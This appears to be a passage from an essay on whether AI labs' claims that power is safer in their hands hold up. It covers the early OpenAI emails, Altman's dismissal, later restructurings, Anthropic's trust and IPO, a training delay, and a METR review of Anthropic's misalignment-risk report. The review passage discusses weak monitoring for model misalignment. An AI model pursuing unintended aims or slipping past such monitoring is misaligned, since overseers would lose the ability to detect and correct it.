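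### The fear of an AGI dictatorship

Bankman-Fried invested $500 million in the AI company Anthropic, and that stake later helped repay FTX's customers. The AI companies belong here because their founders gave the same reason for seeking power, that it would be safer in their hands. Their case involves nothing comparable to Bankman-Fried's crimes.

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. That December they and several others founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory. The email became public because Musk sued OpenAI, accusing its leaders of abandoning the purpose he had given it money for.

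The most revealing of the disclosed emails dates from September 2017, when the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Altman for himself and Greg Brockman, another founder. He warned that the proposed structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control" over AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). Musk had said he didn't want such control, but the negotiations had convinced Sutskever and Brockman that it mattered a great deal to him. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's laboratory DeepMind, might create "an AGI dictatorship". Sutskever shared that fear, and concluded that it would be a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator if he chose to.

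Sutskever and Brockman also told Altman that they couldn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, since his reasons kept changing, and they asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. Musk replied that he had had enough, and left the board the next year.

Sutskever and Brockman did two things that Dana should do. They judged Musk by how he negotiated rather than by what he said he wanted, and they objected to a structure that would be dangerous even if he meant well. But they also had an interest in the outcome, because they would have more say if Musk had less. None of the four used these doubts as a reason to stop building AGI. They all assumed that somebody worse would build it if they didn't.

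### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In 2019 OpenAI, a non-profit, set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their profits. The non-profit's board controlled the company. Altman, who ran it, said in June 2023 that it was important that the board could fire him. The board fired him on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board.

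A right to dismiss somebody may be useless if everyone else can walk out. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but Microsoft had the money and the computers. Many employees also had a financial interest in the outcome, because they were about to sell shares at a high price. Dana's board could be in the same position if all the clinics depended on donors loyal to her.

Altman's supporters can answer that the directors gave almost no explanation, and that the people who worked with him every day wanted him back. A law firm later concluded that his conduct had not required the board to remove him. But the new board hired the firm and published only a summary of its findings, so outsiders must take much of this on trust.

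OpenAI planned to end the non-profit's control, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which has to consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the directors. The restructuring also removed the caps on investors' profits. OpenAI argues that a laboratory can't compete without tens of billions of dollars, which investors would not provide on the old terms. That may be true, but it also means OpenAI loosened the limits on itself when they made it harder to raise money.

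### Anthropic's wager

Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic admits that it is in a peculiar position, since it thinks AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and is building it anyway. It calls this "a calculated bet" and argues that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about it.

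This is the claim about somebody worse, and it needs the same checks as Dana's. Other companies would clearly build advanced AI without Anthropic, but they may not have built it as fast, because a new competitor can make the others hurry, much as Ngo's planners strengthen their own opponents. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, so this part of the bet rests on judgement.

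Its investors faced a smaller version of the same question. One early investor has argued online that the founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere, perhaps at a better price, and that he spends his profits from AI on making it safer. He conceded that his investment signalled approval and might yet prove harmful. A critic suggested that investors with such doubts should publish them before they invest, because they will find it harder to speak out afterwards. This safeguard would take little effort and would also help engineers deciding whether to work there.

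Anthropic has tried to limit its leaders' power through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it announced in 2023. The trustees own no shares in the company, and the plan gave them the right to choose a growing number of its directors and eventually a majority. This meets Dana's need for a board she didn't pick. But under the published terms, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust has also never faced a public test like the one OpenAI's board failed.

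The pressure on Anthropic has grown. On 19 November 2026 it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. By the end of the day investors valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. Many of the new shareholders presumably want a good return, and they may not share the founders' reasons for building AI. But a public company also has to disclose more about itself.

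### A delay and an outside review

On 30 November, eleven days after the share sale, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

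A company that cared only about money would be less likely to delay its main product, so the announcement is some evidence of good faith. But that evidence is weak if the company gives up little by delaying. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic also decided on the delay by itself and can end it without anyone else's agreement. Outsiders would learn more if the company followed a fixed rule and someone outside it decided when the conditions had been met.

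METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a more direct check in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

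The review counts partly in Anthropic's favour, because the company showed outsiders unflattering evidence and the outsiders published their criticisms. But the review's reassuring conclusion is like saying that Dana is safe because she controls only $2 million. It would no longer hold once the models became more capable, and Anthropic is working to make them so.

| Claim | What outsiders have checked or can check | What rests on the company's word |
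|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's foundation controls the company | Two attorneys general examined the restructuring | The directors would overrule the chief executive at investors' expense |
| Anthropic's trust restrains its leaders | The trust's published powers and the directors it chooses | The trustees would use those powers in a serious dispute |
| The risk from Anthropic's models was low in July 2026 | METR tentatively agreed, after seeing some unpublished evidence | Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk |
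| Anthropic has delayed training for safety | The announcement, and when later models come out | The work has stopped, and staff are using the time on security and alignment |

### The best defence and the best objection

The companies' best defence is that refusing to build AI would not have stopped it. Google was already working on it in 2015, and Chinese laboratories now publish models only months behind the best American ones. If careful people had stayed out, the technology might have arrived at nearly the same time, with fewer people inside the companies trying to make it safe. A cautious company also needs money and good models to study the most capable systems, show that safety measures are affordable and speak to governments with some authority. OpenAI and Anthropic also accepted limits that most companies never consider, including directors whom the shareholders don't choose.

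The critics' best objection is that each company used the danger from the others as its reason to speed up. OpenAI's founders feared Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a safer rival, so people who all worried about a race ended up competing in one. Each founder may be sincere, but the companies decide how much risk everyone else will bear, and nobody outside them got a vote. The companies' limits have also either given way or not been tested when a great deal of money was at stake. The people making these decisions will become very rich if things go well. If they are wrong, the public will suffer most of the harm, as FTX's customers did.

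The defence is stronger than the objection on whether AI would have arrived anyway, but weaker on who should decide how fast to go. A company can accept both points by asking for limits that it couldn't lift by itself and that would bind its rivals too. Outsiders can then see whether it still supports those limits when they would make it lose its lead.
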